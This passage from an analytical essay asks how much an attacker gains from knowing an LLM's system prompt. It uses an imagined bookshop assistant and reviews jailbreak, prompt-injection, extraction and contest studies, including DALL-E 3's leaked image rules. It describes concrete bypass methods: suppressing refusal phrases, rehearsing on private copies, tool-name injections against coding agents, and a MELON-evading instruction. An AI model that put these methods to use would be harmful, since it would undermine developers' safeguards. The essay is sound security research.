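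The customer could be more direct, quoting the spoiler rule and telling the assistant that it doesn't apply today. Or they could tell the assistant never to say "No spoilers here!", the phrase the prompt prescribes for refusals. The first approach requires only the gist of the rule. The second requires the exact refusal phrase, which anyone who has been refused once will know.

Competing objectives could explain why this might work. Wei and colleagues tested a technique they called refusal suppression, in which the user forbids the words and phrases that models typically use to refuse. Once the model begins an answer without them, it tends to continue. The technique got GPT-4 to answer requests it would normally refuse. When the researchers reversed the instructions, for instance by inviting the model to consider apologising, it gave no forbidden answers.

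Yang and colleagues looked inside models for another explanation. As a model generates each word, it scores every earlier token for relevance, and a function called softmax turns the scores into shares of attention. Each share is proportional to e^s, where s is the token's score, so a token that leads another by two points gets about 7.4 times as much attention. During prompt extraction, the attacker's words gained such a lead, and the model's attention shifted away from the developer's instruction to keep the prompt secret, a shift the researchers call attention drift.

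Their experiments were about extraction. Quoting a rule could have the opposite effect by reminding the model of it. Manipulation became less effective when Nakash and colleagues repeated the relevant parts of the airline's policy before each of the agent's replies. An attacker who quotes the spoiler rule may be giving the model a similar reminder.

Nakash and colleagues also tried a command to override the agent's instructions, without naming any rule. It succeeded in 47.5% of conversations, compared with 42.5% when the user simply asked for the forbidden action. The difference was four conversations out of 80, too small to show much of an effect.

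Kim and colleagues come closest to testing a named instruction. In one defence they examined, ChatGPT paraphrased each question before it reached the model, which scrambled the attack strings. The defence success rate was close to 100% on all three models. The researchers then simulated an attacker who knew about the paraphrasing by adding an instruction that told ChatGPT to repeat the attack string unchanged after paraphrasing the rest. The rate fell to 10.2%, 17.9% and 37.5% on the three models.

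ChatGPT's only instruction in that experiment was to paraphrase, however, so nothing in its prompt told it to watch for attacks. A prompt that explicitly forbids something may be harder to cancel. The claim that naming a rule helps an attacker get round it therefore rests mostly on reasoning, with some support from a related experiment.

The model fails to enforce the rule here, and clearer wording may not fix that. Nakash and colleagues restructured the airline agent's prompt to say that the policy outranked anything the user wrote. They concluded that this was not enough, because models that recognised the ranking did not always follow it. An output filter that detects endings could still stop the answer, because the customer's argument would not affect whether the reply contained one.

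### Rehearsing on a copy

A customer who knows both Harbour Lane's prompt and the model the shop rents can run the model with that prompt in private and test thousands of messages without the shop noticing. They then send the real assistant only the one that worked. This method uses the whole prompt, since every sentence in it may affect how the model responds.

The strongest evidence comes from another part of the purple experiment. Kim and colleagues placed four sample exchanges before the user's question, each showing the assistant declining to answer a question about purple. On Vicuna, this stopped every attack string the search had found without the samples. They then repeated the search with the samples in place, and the defence success rate fell from 100% to 6.7%.

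On the other two models, the old strings already defeated the defence almost every time, so knowing the added text made a large difference on only one of the three. The researchers also had the models' weights, which an attacker who only rents the model would not have.

Rehearsal also hides how much work an attack takes. On one model, the search originally needed a 20-token string and 100 steps. After the researchers trained the model to avoid the word, it needed at least 100 tokens and more than 500 steps. Further training against the attack strings raised this to 300 tokens and 2,300 steps. The operator of a live service might notice thousands of strange messages from one account, but can't see attempts made on the attacker's own computer.

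It isn't clear how accurate the copied prompt has to be. The Vicuna result shows that leaving out a few exchanges can make an attack fail. Similarly, jailbreaks that researchers found on Llama-2-7b-chat with a long system message mostly failed when that message was removed. A loose summary might still be enough for an attack in ordinary language, which depends less on an exact sequence of characters.

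Some attackers can practise without reading the prompt. Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* that a coding agent has the same internal instructions in every installation. An attacker can therefore install the product and practise on their own copy.

Attackers who rehearse on a private copy exploit weak enforcement of the rules, though the copy is also useful for finding gaps in a rule. The best protection is something the live service has and the copy lacks, such as an output filter the attacker can't reproduce. Changing the prompt may also spoil an attack tuned to the old one, at least until the attacker obtains the new version.

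### Using the names of tools and steps

Suppose Harbour Lane adds to its prompt that the assistant can reserve a book with a tool called hold_copy, after checking the customer's loyalty card. A customer who has read this might say that the card check is complete and ask the assistant to run hold_copy. The request uses the tool's correct name and comes at the right point in the procedure, so it looks like the natural next step.

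Xie and colleagues used this idea in a prompt injection against six coding agents, including Cursor and Claude Code. They extracted each agent's instructions, then built a malicious add-on tool that presented a harmful command as the last step of a routine set-up. They tailored the add-on to each agent by naming the tool that the agent uses to run commands, avoiding wording known to trigger refusals, and copying the formatting of the agent's own prompt. The victim was a programmer who had connected the add-on and asked the agent for something innocent, such as a maze game.

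The attack succeeded in at least eight of ten attempts against the older versions in 15 of 25 combinations of agent and model. Results for the newer versions varied widely. The attack never worked on the new Claude Code and worked at most three times in ten on the new Cursor, but it succeeded every time on Cline, Windsurf and Trae when they ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

These figures show that the complete attack was effective, but not how much the leaked instructions contributed, because the researchers did not run the same attack without the leaked details. Their closest comparison measured the benefit of splitting the malicious instructions between the add-on's description and the tool's output, rather than putting them all in the description.

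Xie and colleagues also report that rules in a prompt can help even when an attacker has read them. Cline's and Trae's prompts restricted which commands the agent could run, while Cursor's had no comparable rule. With GPT-5, the attack worked in two of ten attempts each on Cline and Trae, and in nine of ten on Cursor. But with Grok 4 it worked every time on both Cline and Cursor, so the effect of the rules seems to depend heavily on the model.

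An attacker who wants to call a tool directly needs its exact name. Otherwise, a rough description may be enough, because a model can often work out what "the terminal" means. Yang and colleagues found details of workflows, such as tool names and inputs, in 5.1% of the applications that leaked their prompts. They also cite a public report on Windsurf, in which attackers could use details from a leaked prompt to make a poorly protected web-reading tool send out private configuration files.

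This is another failure of enforcement, and the remedy is to have software check permission when the tool runs. That check has to be binding. Claude Code used a second model to inspect commands, and in one test with an older version, it correctly flagged the malicious command as unsafe. But the main model received that warning only as advice. The add-on had already misled the main model, which classified the warning as a false alarm and ran the command.

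If Harbour Lane's reservation software checked the loyalty card itself, the customer's claim would have no effect. The shop could then publish the name hold_copy without much worry.

### Attacks that don't need the prompt

Many jailbreaks work without knowledge of the developer's rules. Wei and colleagues ran GPT-4 with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", which contains no restrictions. Their attacks still succeeded on all 32 harmful requests in a set they adapted from the companies' own safety tests. In *Breaking the Code*, a single request with no jailbreaking strategy succeeded more than 70% of the time on several older models. These experiments tested refusal training, which a developer's prompt doesn't describe.

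Rules that exist only in the prompt can fail in the same way. A customer who has never seen the spoiler rule might ask the assistant to write a scene in which two friends discuss the last page of a novel. Another might ask what happens in each chapter in turn, from the first to the last. Fictional framing and gradual questioning are both standard techniques, and neither requires the customer to know that a rule exists.

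Zoppi Serpa and colleagues cite a 2025 study of 14,904 custom versions of ChatGPT, which found that 92.2% were vulnerable to prompt extraction. Only vulnerability to role-play attacks was more common. An attacker could therefore have obtained the prompt for most of those chatbots, but could probably have used role-play instead.

As described earlier, ordinary use can also reveal many of a prompt's rules. An attacker might even discover the exception for teachers by luck, since claiming to be a teacher is a fairly obvious thing to try. An exception for customers who mention the shop's cat would be much harder to guess.

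An attacker who has read the system prompt can skip guesses that would fail. Nakash and colleagues observed that a firm refusal usually stopped an attack, although persistence sometimes overcame the refusal. Getting the pretext right the first time could be valuable if a service keeps records of its users or suspends suspicious accounts. At Harbour Lane, however, a customer whose first story fails can open a new chat and try another.

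## How much does knowing the prompt raise an attack's success?

To measure what an attacker gains by reading a system prompt, researchers would ideally compare attackers who have read it with attackers who haven't, keeping everything else the same. Suppose 200 customers try to learn the endings of the same 20 novels from the Harbour Lane assistant. The assistant uses the same model and prompt for everyone, and each customer may send ten messages per novel. A coin toss decides which customers read the prompt first. The difference between the two groups' success rates is how much knowing the prompt helps.

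A third group should receive a false prompt, written in the same style for a different shop. Otherwise the researchers couldn't tell whether the real rules had helped or whether any text that looks like a system prompt would have helped as much. Li and colleagues' chatbot experiment, described earlier, left this question open. The researchers would also have to watch for uninformed customers who extract the prompt during the experiment, since they would then effectively belong to the informed group.

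The number of tries affects the answer more than one might expect. If each message succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k messages is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose p, the chance that one message succeeds, is 4% for customers who haven't read the prompt and 12% for those who have. With one message each, the gap is 8 percentage points. With ten messages it is about 39 points (33.5% against 72.1%). With a hundred it is less than 2 points, because nearly everyone in both groups succeeds. How much reading the prompt helps can therefore depend heavily on how many messages a customer sends.

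Several experiments come close to this design, but each lacks at least one of its conditions.

### Attacking GPT-4V with its own prompt

Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this question most directly in *Jailbreaking GPT-4V via Self-Adversarial Attacks with System Prompts*. GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepted images, normally refused to identify real people in photographs, even famous ones. The researchers tried to make it name the celebrities in 100 photographs.

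The researchers first extracted the system prompt by showing the model the start of an invented conversation, in which an assistant is about to recite its instructions, and asking it to complete the text. This worked 72% of the time. They then gave the extracted prompt to another copy of the model, which looked for weaknesses in it and wrote a jailbreak. When a jailbreak failed, that copy received the target's reply and tried again.

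For comparison, the researchers tried plain requests and a generic jailbreak, which told the model how to begin its answer and which words of refusal to avoid. They also improved the prompt-derived jailbreaks by hand, and tested translations into Chinese and Thai. These were the attack success rates:

| Attack | English | Chinese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Generic jailbreak | 0% | 0% | 0% |
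| Jailbreak derived from the prompt | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| The same, edited by hand | 99% | 82% | 54% |

An attack counted as a success if the model gave any real person's name, even the wrong one. In English, the automatic jailbreaks got the model to name the right person for 52% of the photographs, and the edited jailbreaks did so for 95%. In Chinese, the automatic jailbreaks produced five names, all wrong.

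We can't attribute the whole rise from 0% to 59% to knowing the prompt, because the two attacks also differ in other ways. The generic jailbreak was a fixed text, while a capable model wrote the prompt-derived ones for this target and revised them after failures. Both prompt-derived versions used the same extracted prompt, so the further rise to 99% came from human edits, which added a cover story and the two tricks from the generic jailbreak. Wu and colleagues don't report how well the cover story worked without the prompt-derived text.

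The translations also show that an attack's success depends heavily on things other than knowing the prompt. The attacker knew as much about the prompt in Thai as in English, yet the success rate of the automatic jailbreaks fell from 59% in English to 0% in Thai.

Wu and colleagues' ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see what it contributes, is closer to the ideal. They allowed the jailbreak writer at most two rounds. It produced a working jailbreak 12% of the time in one round and 27% in two when it had the system prompt, and none without it.

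Another passage in the paper gives the two-round figure as 39%. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but 12 and 27 add up to 39, so 27% may be the share of runs that first succeeded in the second round, and 39% the share that had succeeded by the end of it.

It also doesn't give the number of runs without the prompt, which matters because none of them succeeded. If the prompt made no difference and the true two-round rate was 27% either way, ten runs would all fail about 4% of the time, so ten failures would be fairly good evidence that the prompt helped. Five runs would all fail about 21% of the time, so five failures would be much weaker evidence.

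The comparison also put the uninformed attacker at an unfair disadvantage. The writer's job was to study a system prompt and turn its weaknesses into a jailbreak, so without a prompt it had nothing to study. An uninformed attacker using a method designed for that situation might have achieved a success rate above zero.

Wu and colleagues suspected that a model is easier to manipulate with text that closely resembles its own system prompt. If they were right, some of the benefit of knowing the prompt came from this resemblance. A false prompt with the wrong rules might have provided that part of the benefit too, so it would have been a useful control. They also report that paraphrases of the prompt could still get past the model's limits, and suggest that an attacker may only need the prompt's meaning.

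The rules themselves may have helped with one of the edited jailbreaks, which presents the photograph as an entry in a contest for lifelike animation. In a separate experiment on LLaVA, an open model that reads images, the researchers wrote a safety prompt that permits the identification of animated characters but not of real people. If GPT-4V's prompt made the same exception, the cover story works by making the photograph seem to qualify for it.

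The ablation is decent evidence that knowing the prompt helped this method in the first two rounds, on one task and one model from 2023. It can't show how large the advantage would have been after ten rounds, or over a better attacker that didn't know the prompt.

### What the prompt was protecting

Kim and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison in an appendix to their purple experiment. They gave three small models a one-sentence system prompt that forbade the word "purple", and attacked them with strings of characters from an automated search. Some of the strings came from a search on the model without the prompt. For the others, the researchers ran the search again with the prompt in place. The models, the forbidden word and the search method stayed the same. The table gives the share of answers in which each model avoided the word:

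| Model | Strings found without the prompt | Strings found with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat | 86.3% | 0.7% |
| Vicuna | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama-IT | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Every answer either contains "purple" or doesn't, so the attack and defence success rates here add up to 100%. On Llama-2-chat, including the prompt in the search raised the attack success rate from 13.7% to 99.3%. On the other two models it added less than 3 points, because strings found without using the prompt already worked almost every time.

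The gain differs between models because it is limited by how often the attack already succeeds. If an attacker who doesn't know the prompt succeeds at a rate u, knowing it can add at most 100% − u. An attacker therefore gains nothing from reading a prompt that stops no attacks, and the largest gains are possible where the prompt was giving real protection, as it was on Llama-2-chat.

The second search used additional computing that the first set of strings didn't get, but more searching without the prompt probably wouldn't have had the same effect. The original strings already succeeded nearly every time against the models without the prompt, so the search had little left to improve.

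A more serious limit is that these attackers had the models' weights, as they did throughout the purple experiment. Knowing the prompt also meant only that the search ran on an exact copy of the defended model, as in the rehearsals described earlier, not that anyone read the sentence about purple and thought of a way around it.

The anonymous study from 2024 on system messages suggests that rehearsal can matter without access to the weights. Its authors collected 300 jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which outsiders could query but not download, under each of three conditions: with no system message, a short one and a long one. They then replayed each set under the other two conditions. *Is the System Message Really Important for Jailbreaks in Large Language Models?* gives these success rates:

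| Jailbreaks collected with | Replayed with no message | Replayed with the short message | Replayed with the long message |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | (100%) | 17% | 14% |
| The short message | 81% | (100%) | 38% |
| The long message | 91% | 84% | (100%) |

As before, the figures in brackets are 100% by construction, so the fall from 100% to 14% overstates what an attacker loses by practising without the message. Against the long message, an attacker who had practised with the short one succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 14% for an attacker who had practised with none. Jailbreaks that had beaten the long message usually worked without it. An attacker who doesn't know the prompt might therefore do well to practise against a strict one and hope that the real one is weaker.

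That strategy is less reliable on other models. Only 36% of the jailbreaks collected with the long message on Llama-2-7b-chat worked without it, compared with 68% on the larger Llama-2-13b-chat.

The researchers also replaced the system messages with synonymous ones of about the same length, which changed the success rates significantly on every model except the two versions of Vicuna. So a loose summary of the system prompt may be enough for an attack in ordinary language, as Wu and colleagues believed, but not for one that an automated tool has tuned to a particular wording.

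Many jailbreak papers change the system prompt without changing what the attacker knows. *RAID* (2025) presents an automated attack that succeeded almost every time on models without system prompts, but only 60% of the time on Llama-2-7B with a basic one. The success rate of a rival method, COLD-Attack, fell from 50% with the basic prompt to 20% with a more complex one. These drops show how much protection a prompt can give, and so how much success an attacker might regain by knowing it, but not how much the attacker would actually regain.

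### Knowledge, feedback and effort

An adaptive attack can beat a static one because the attacker knows the prompt, but also because the attacker learns from feedback, such as seeing which messages produce "No spoilers here!", or spends a whole weekend on the problem.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the study of 12 defences that Willison summarised, includes two that protect an agent from prompt injection by changing its prompt. These are Spotlighting, the marking defence mentioned earlier, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on task. The researchers report that static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, and adaptive attacks more than 95% of the time.

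The static attack was a fixed template from AgentDojo, a set of test tasks in which agents handle things like email and travel bookings. In the adaptive attack, one language model wrote the malicious text and another scored the result from 1 to 10. The writer saw the agent's response and the score, then tried again, up to 800 times per task. The detailed results, on 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, look rather different from the headline:

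| Model | Static: no defence | Static: Spotlighting | Static: Sandwiching | Adaptive: no defence | Adaptive: Spotlighting | Adaptive: Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 28% | 21% | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 28% | 25% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 1% | 4% | 96% | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 47% | 69% |

The 1% comes from MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist prompt injection. Static attacks rarely worked on it even without an added defence. On Gemini, Spotlighting reduced their success rate only from 30% to 28%.

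With no defence in place, switching from the static to the adaptive attack on Gemini raised success from 30% to 100%. Knowledge of Spotlighting can't explain that increase, so there's little reason to think it caused the similar increase when Spotlighting was running. Feedback and effort seem to account for nearly all of the increase.

The number of tries shows the same pattern. On Gemini, the median number needed for a first success was 13 with no defence and 14 with either of the two prompt-based defences. On MetaSecAlign, it was 37 in all three cases. Nasr and colleagues also saw no measurable difference in which types of attack succeeded with and without the defences. Since these defences barely hindered the attacks, knowing their wording would give an attacker little advantage.

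GPT-5 Mini is the exception. Spotlighting reduced adaptive success on it from 75% to 47%, so a better-informed attacker could regain up to 28 percentage points. Nasr and colleagues think a larger budget would be enough to regain them, though they didn't test this. Sandwiching made less difference on the same model, about five tasks out of 80.

They also tested RPO, a prompt-based defence against jailbreaks that adds protective text tuned by an automated search against known attacks. Two kinds of adaptive attack beat it 98% and 96% of the time. In the first, the attacking model had read the original paper's description of the defence. There is no result for the same attacker without that description, so we can't tell how much the description helped.

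Another part of the study does separate knowledge from feedback. MELON is a defence that runs an agent twice. The first run is normal. In the second, MELON replaces the user's request with a hidden instruction to only summarise what the agent's tools returned. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the action probably came from text planted in the tool results rather than from the user, so MELON raises an alarm.

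On Llama 3.3, the static attack got past MELON 23% of the time. The adaptive attack reached 76% even though the attacker hadn't been told about the defence, because some of its texts happened to work only in the normal run. Nasr and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of MELON's paper and code. The attacker soon exploited the difference between the runs by adding an instruction for the agent to ignore the malicious instructions if it was only summarising, which raised the success rate to 95%.

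In this experiment, feedback and many tries added 53 points, and knowledge added another 19. But the attacker learned about MELON last, when it was failing only 24% of the time, so knowledge couldn't have added more than 24 points. Knowledge might have added much more to a single try, since the static attack succeeded only 23% of the time, but the researchers didn't test that. The 19 points also amount to only about 15 tasks, and the researchers note that their search varies a lot from run to run. MELON also relies on a hidden procedure, which is a different kind of secret from a rule about spoilers.

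*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) reports a smaller experiment on the effect of individual facts. Its injections present the attacker's request as an important extra task. Including the correct names of the user and the model raised the success rate by 4.1%, while wrong names lowered it slightly. The wrong names serve the same purpose as the false prompt in the ideal experiment, and the result suggests that accuracy mattered, not just the use of names. For comparison, choosing the most effective of several wordings for each task added 2.5%. Both effects are small, but two names are a very small part of what a system prompt might contain.

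Attackers can also do most of their work before attacking the target model. In *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) assumed an attacker who doesn't know the system prompt and can send only one message. Their tool breaks known jailbreaks into short components, checks that each still works by itself, and combines several into one text. The researchers refined these combinations in trials on DeepSeek and Llama 3 before the main test.

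On eight widely used models, the tool needed an average of between 1.01 and 2.81 queries to find a weakness, so reading the prompt could save such an attacker fewer than two queries on average. But the tool was tested on a standard list of harmful requests, so the main obstacle was probably refusal training. If a rule exists only in one shop's prompt, an attacker may learn more by reading that prompt.

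### Contests with visible and hidden prompts

Public contests produce far more attacks than laboratory experiments do, and their rules determine what the attackers can see. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes HackAPrompt, a 2023 contest in which more than 2,800 people attacked ten prompts that the organisers had taken from real companies or based on theirs. Each prompt gave a model an ordinary job, such as translating a sentence, and the contestants had to make the model print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key.

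The contest website displayed the prompt above the box where contestants typed, then showed them the combined text. The organisers had followed the best practice of the time and thought their prompts were robust, but contestants beat nine of the ten within a few days. Nobody beat the tenth, which accepted only emoji. In the practice area, 7.7% of 560,161 attempts succeeded.

In the online game Tensor Trust, by contrast, attackers saw neither the prompt nor the access code, according to *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023). Each player protected an imaginary bank account with a prompt that told a model to say "access granted" only to someone who entered the right code, and other players tried to get in. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, October 2026) analyzed the game's complete records and found that 7.9% of 415,644 attacks on other players succeeded.

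The success rates are almost the same, 7.7% with the prompt visible and 7.9% with it hidden, but the contests differed in too many other ways to conclude that seeing the prompt makes no difference. HackAPrompt's organisers wrote its prompts once, banned certain words in some challenges and rewarded short attacks. Tensor Trust's players wrote their own defences and could change them after a break-in. The contests also used different mixes of models.

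Even within HackAPrompt, the success rate depends on which attempts one counts. Contestants experimented freely in the practice area and then submitted their best work for scoring, and 83.2% of those submissions succeeded. The practice and scored attempts came from the same people working on the same challenges, and the prompt was visible to them throughout.

Tensor Trust's players also often wrote the access code into their own prompts, and many attackers learned to extract the prompt and then enter the code. Some of the 7.9% therefore came from attackers who had read at least part of the hidden prompt.

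Knowing the access code gave these attackers nearly everything they needed, since entering it usually opened the account, though sometimes only after several tries. Most rules in system prompts don't work like passwords. A customer who reads that the assistant must never reveal endings still has to find a way around the rule. The exception for teachers is closer to a password, because the customer only needs to make the right claim. High success rates in games with hidden codes are therefore a poor guide to how much an attacker gains from reading an ordinary rule.

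Players also learned from attacks that had worked. Tensor Trust showed each player the full text and result of every attack on their account. Chen and colleagues found that when an attack broke a player's defence, the player used it against someone else within a week 10.0% of the time, compared with 0.03% for comparable attacks that were circulating at the time but hadn't reached that player.

In the analysis, 23.2% of successful hijacks, meaning attacks that got the model to grant access without the code, used a text that the attacker had first received as an attack on their own prompt. Knowing what works in general was evidently a fair substitute for knowing the particular prompt.

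When owners came back within a week of a break-in, they changed their defence 78% of the time. After a change, the success rate of attacks from the same family fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to other defenders. But the owners had read the attack that beat them and could rewrite their defence to stop it, so an arbitrary change of wording might achieve less.

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants attacked agents without knowing that a defence might be running. They still beat Spotlighting 265 times and Prompt Sandwiching 178 times, so people can get past a prompt-based defence without knowing that it exists.

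The success rates from this contest are hard to use for finer comparisons. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% of attempts succeeded with the Spotlighting defence and 28.8% without it, and the rate was higher with the defence on four of the six models. Spotlighting probably didn't help the attackers; the rates more likely reflect who attempted which challenge, how skilled they were, and how often they resubmitted an attack that had already worked. Any effect of knowing the prompt could easily be smaller than these differences.

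The contest at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure machine learning, shows most clearly how attackers can make up for a hidden prompt. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules. Teams built 44 defences, each with a six-character secret in the system prompt and, if they wished, filters on the model's answers. The attackers couldn't see the prompts, but they could practise on every defence as much as they liked, with random secrets in place of the real one. In the scored round, a team lost 50 of a possible 1,050 points for each new chat.

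Teams obtained a secret in only 4% of the 137,063 chats, but they usually tried many times. Of the 1,186 pairings in which a team attacked a particular defence, 610 (51%) had at least one success, and each defence was broken by at least one team.

The most successful attackers worked out how the defences functioned. For example, several defenders had put false secrets in their prompts as decoys. Members of one winning team noticed that the model kept giving the same wrong answers however they phrased the request, and guessed that these were decoys. They then told the model to disregard each one in turn until it produced the real secret. Other teams found that a defence responded differently when an answer contained the true secret, and used this to check their guesses without using a scored attempt.

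Some attackers had an advantage because they had built defences themselves. They assumed that their rivals had thought of similar tricks, and Debenedetti and colleagues report that this was largely true. Keeping a prompt secret may therefore hide less from attackers than it seems to if the prompt resembles those of other developers.

The best teams thus learned about the defences even though the prompts were hidden, and this knowledge appears to have helped them. It is harder to say how much, because teams that are good at working out defences are probably also good at attacking them in other ways, and might have won without learning about the decoys. The organisers could have measured the effect of this knowledge by giving half the teams the prompts at the start of the practice round.

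## What changes when the hidden prompt governs an image generator?

The attacks described so far aimed to elicit text or actions. Even GPT-4V, which Wu and colleagues attacked using its own system prompt, took pictures as input but answered only in text. In many image services, the system prompt governs a language model that writes a description, and a separate image generator turns that description into a picture. An attacker who knows the system prompt therefore knows the rules for the description, although the attacker's goal is the picture.

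### From request to picture

Suppose Harbour Lane lets customers design their own bookmarks. The shop doesn't want pictures of living authors, so it uses the system prompt to instruct the assistant to replace any living author's name with "a novelist". A customer then asks for a famous living author riding a whale.

Software may check the message before it reaches the assistant. A blocklist rejects messages that contain certain names, while a text classifier estimates whether the whole message is a request for something forbidden. Both work separately from the system prompt, so a customer who has read the prompt still doesn't know which names are on the list.

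If the message gets through, the language model reads it together with the system prompt. It may refuse. Otherwise it rephrases the request for the image generator, a step called prompt rewriting, and here it should send "a novelist riding a whale". Knowing the system prompt helps the customer most at this step, because the model is following the developer's written rules. The customer could describe the author's white beard and sailor's cap without giving a name, or say that the author died last year.

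The image generator receives the rewritten description but not the rule about authors, so the customer can't persuade it to make an exception. Its limits come mostly from training. If its makers removed most pictures of a certain kind from the training data, it may draw such things badly even when the description asks for them. It can also draw something nobody requested. For example, if most of the bearded novelists in its training data were the same man, a request for a bearded novelist may produce his likeness.

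An image classifier then examines the finished picture and may block it. This is an output filter, so an excuse in the customer's message has no effect on it, and reading the system prompt seldom helps the attacker.

The forbidden picture reaches the customer only if each of these steps fails. Once a request is past the first checks, let a be the chance that the language model passes on the forbidden detail, b the chance that the generator then draws it, and c the chance that the classifier misses it. The attack succeeds with probability

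a × b × c

Reading the prompt mainly raises a. Suppose it raises a from 20% to 80%, and b is 90%. If the classifier misses 5% of forbidden pictures, the attacker's success rate rises from 0.9% to 3.6%. If it misses half of them, the success rate rises from 9% to 36%, a gain ten times as large in percentage points.

### What DALL-E 3's prompt gave away

In October 2023, OpenAI was offering its image generator DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), which describes the product's risks and safeguards, lists all the steps above.

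In *Now add a walrus*, Willison (2023) asked ChatGPT for a picture of a posh pelican with a monocle at the Monaco Grand Prix. ChatGPT turned this into four longer descriptions, for a photo, an illustration, a watercolour and a vector image. DALL-E 3 then drew one picture from each. Users could click on a picture to read its description.

ChatGPT also revealed its system prompt. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation* printed the text and reported that ChatGPT produced the same version for different accounts, though OpenAI had not confirmed it. Consistency alone proves little, as the JustAsk results showed, but Willison found better evidence. The leaked text ends with a definition of the command for calling DALL-E 3, including a field for a "seed", a number that controls the randomness in a picture. Willison inspected the data passing between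 the browser and ChatGPT and found a real command with the same fields. Reusing a picture's seed then produced nearly the same picture with bow ties added.

The prompt had two rules on public figures. Under one, ChatGPT was not to create images of them and was to suggest other ideas. Under the other, it was to silently replace a person's name, even if misspelt, with a generic description that kept only gender and physique. It was also to write "politician" instead of a revealing title such as "president". Someone reading the prompt couldn't tell whether ChatGPT would refuse a given request or silently replace the name.

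The prompt barred ChatGPT from imitating any artist whose last work was less than 100 years old, such as Picasso or Kahlo, but allowed it to refer directly to Van Gogh or Klimt. It had to replace a forbidden name with three adjectives for the style, an artistic movement or era, and the artist's main medium. If users asked, it had to say that it couldn't reference the artist, without mentioning the policy.

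A reader of the prompt could use the cutoff date to tell which artists were allowed without testing each one. In October 2023 the cutoff was October 1923, so Klimt, who died in 1918, was allowed, but Monet, who was still painting in the mid-1920s, was not. The reader could also see that ChatGPT had to recall when each artist last worked, so it might have accepted a user's false date for an obscure painter, much as the Harbour Lane assistant accepts a false claim to be a teacher.

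The substitute description that the hidden prompt prescribes is less useful to an attacker than it looks, because it shows what the developer already allows. A user could write their own description with three adjectives, "Cubism" and "oil painting", but ChatGPT would have done that for them anyway.

An attacker who read the rule for replacing people's names could also tell what would survive the rewriting. The rule called for only a few minimal changes, so the costume, setting and activity in a request would normally reach the generator, and these can identify a person. In one example from OpenAI, ChatGPT changed "Lebron James" to "a professional basketball player" and left him riding in the Kentucky Derby. The early version of DALL-E 3 sometimes drew the celebrity even after a change like this. OpenAI's testers had also found before release that suggestive keywords could produce a public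 figure without the name, so the trick didn't depend on the leak.

Under one exception, which would have been harder to guess, ChatGPT was to leave a name unchanged if it would appear only as text in the picture. A user who knew this could ask for a banner with a politician's name on it, and the name would reach the generator. The name might also have led DALL-E 3 to draw the politician, but neither Willison nor The Decoder tested this.

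Even if the attempt had worked, the picture would still have had to pass an image classifier trained to recognise public figures. The prompt's rule on artists, however, may have been the only obstacle to a picture in Picasso's style, because the refusal and blocklist that OpenAI describes cover living artists, and Picasso died in 1973.

Users could have worked out much of this without the leak by comparing their requests with the descriptions shown in ChatGPT's interface. These were visible even though the prompt included an instruction not to list them in replies.

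Rewriting image requests according to hidden instructions also goes wrong when nobody is attacking. OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to specify the gender and descent of people in pictures so that vets or bankers, for example, would not all look alike. When a user asked for tiny potato kings, ChatGPT added a Filipino man and a young white woman to the crowd of potatoes. Tuning the system prompt raised the score on OpenAI's test of how well descriptions followed its diversity guidelines from 60.8 to 64.0. Adding a second model to rewrite the descriptions raised the score to 77.1, but OpenAI launched with the system prompt alone, partly because it was faster.

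### Public figures with and without the added safeguards

In the first of two tests involving public figures, OpenAI had GPT-4 write 500 requests for pictures of them. With the early version of DALL-E 3, 2.5% of the pictures showed a public figure. The rate fell to zero after OpenAI added refusals by ChatGPT, a longer blocklist, further rewriting of requests, and the image classifier for public figures.

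The early version evidently already replaced names, so its 2.5% is not the rate for an unprotected generator. The true rate behind the zero could also be higher. If each request produced one picture, a true rate of up to about 0.6% could plausibly give no public figures in 500 pictures.

The second test used 500 requests from early users that OpenAI had found likely to produce public figures. With all the safeguards in place, they ended as follows:

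| Outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT refused | 33.8% |
| The image generation stage refused, for example through the image classifier | 29.0% |
| Picture without a public figure | 36.5% |
| Picture with a public figure | about 0.7% |

These figures give a rough idea of what an attacker could have gained from knowing the prompt. If the prompt had helped them avoid every refusal by ChatGPT, and the previously refused requests had then succeeded as often as the others, the success rate would have risen from 0.7% to about 1.1%. The refused requests might actually succeed more or less often than the others, since ChatGPT probably refused the most blatant ones.

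Defeating the rewriting could matter more. Some of the pictures presumably lacked a public figure only because ChatGPT had removed a name from the prompt. If the name had stayed in, the image classifier would have had to catch those pictures, and OpenAI doesn't report how many it would have caught.

Image classifiers can miss offending content that fills only a small part of a picture. OpenAI tested its classifier for sexual imagery on 64 difficult pictures, many of which had only a small offending area, and the first version caught one. OpenAI then cleaned up the training data, added examples with a small offending patch pasted into a harmless picture, and had the classifier check three sections of each image. The improved version caught 50. An attacker could learn about this weakness from OpenAI's published system card, but not from the leaked prompt.

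### Grok in the winter of 2025–26

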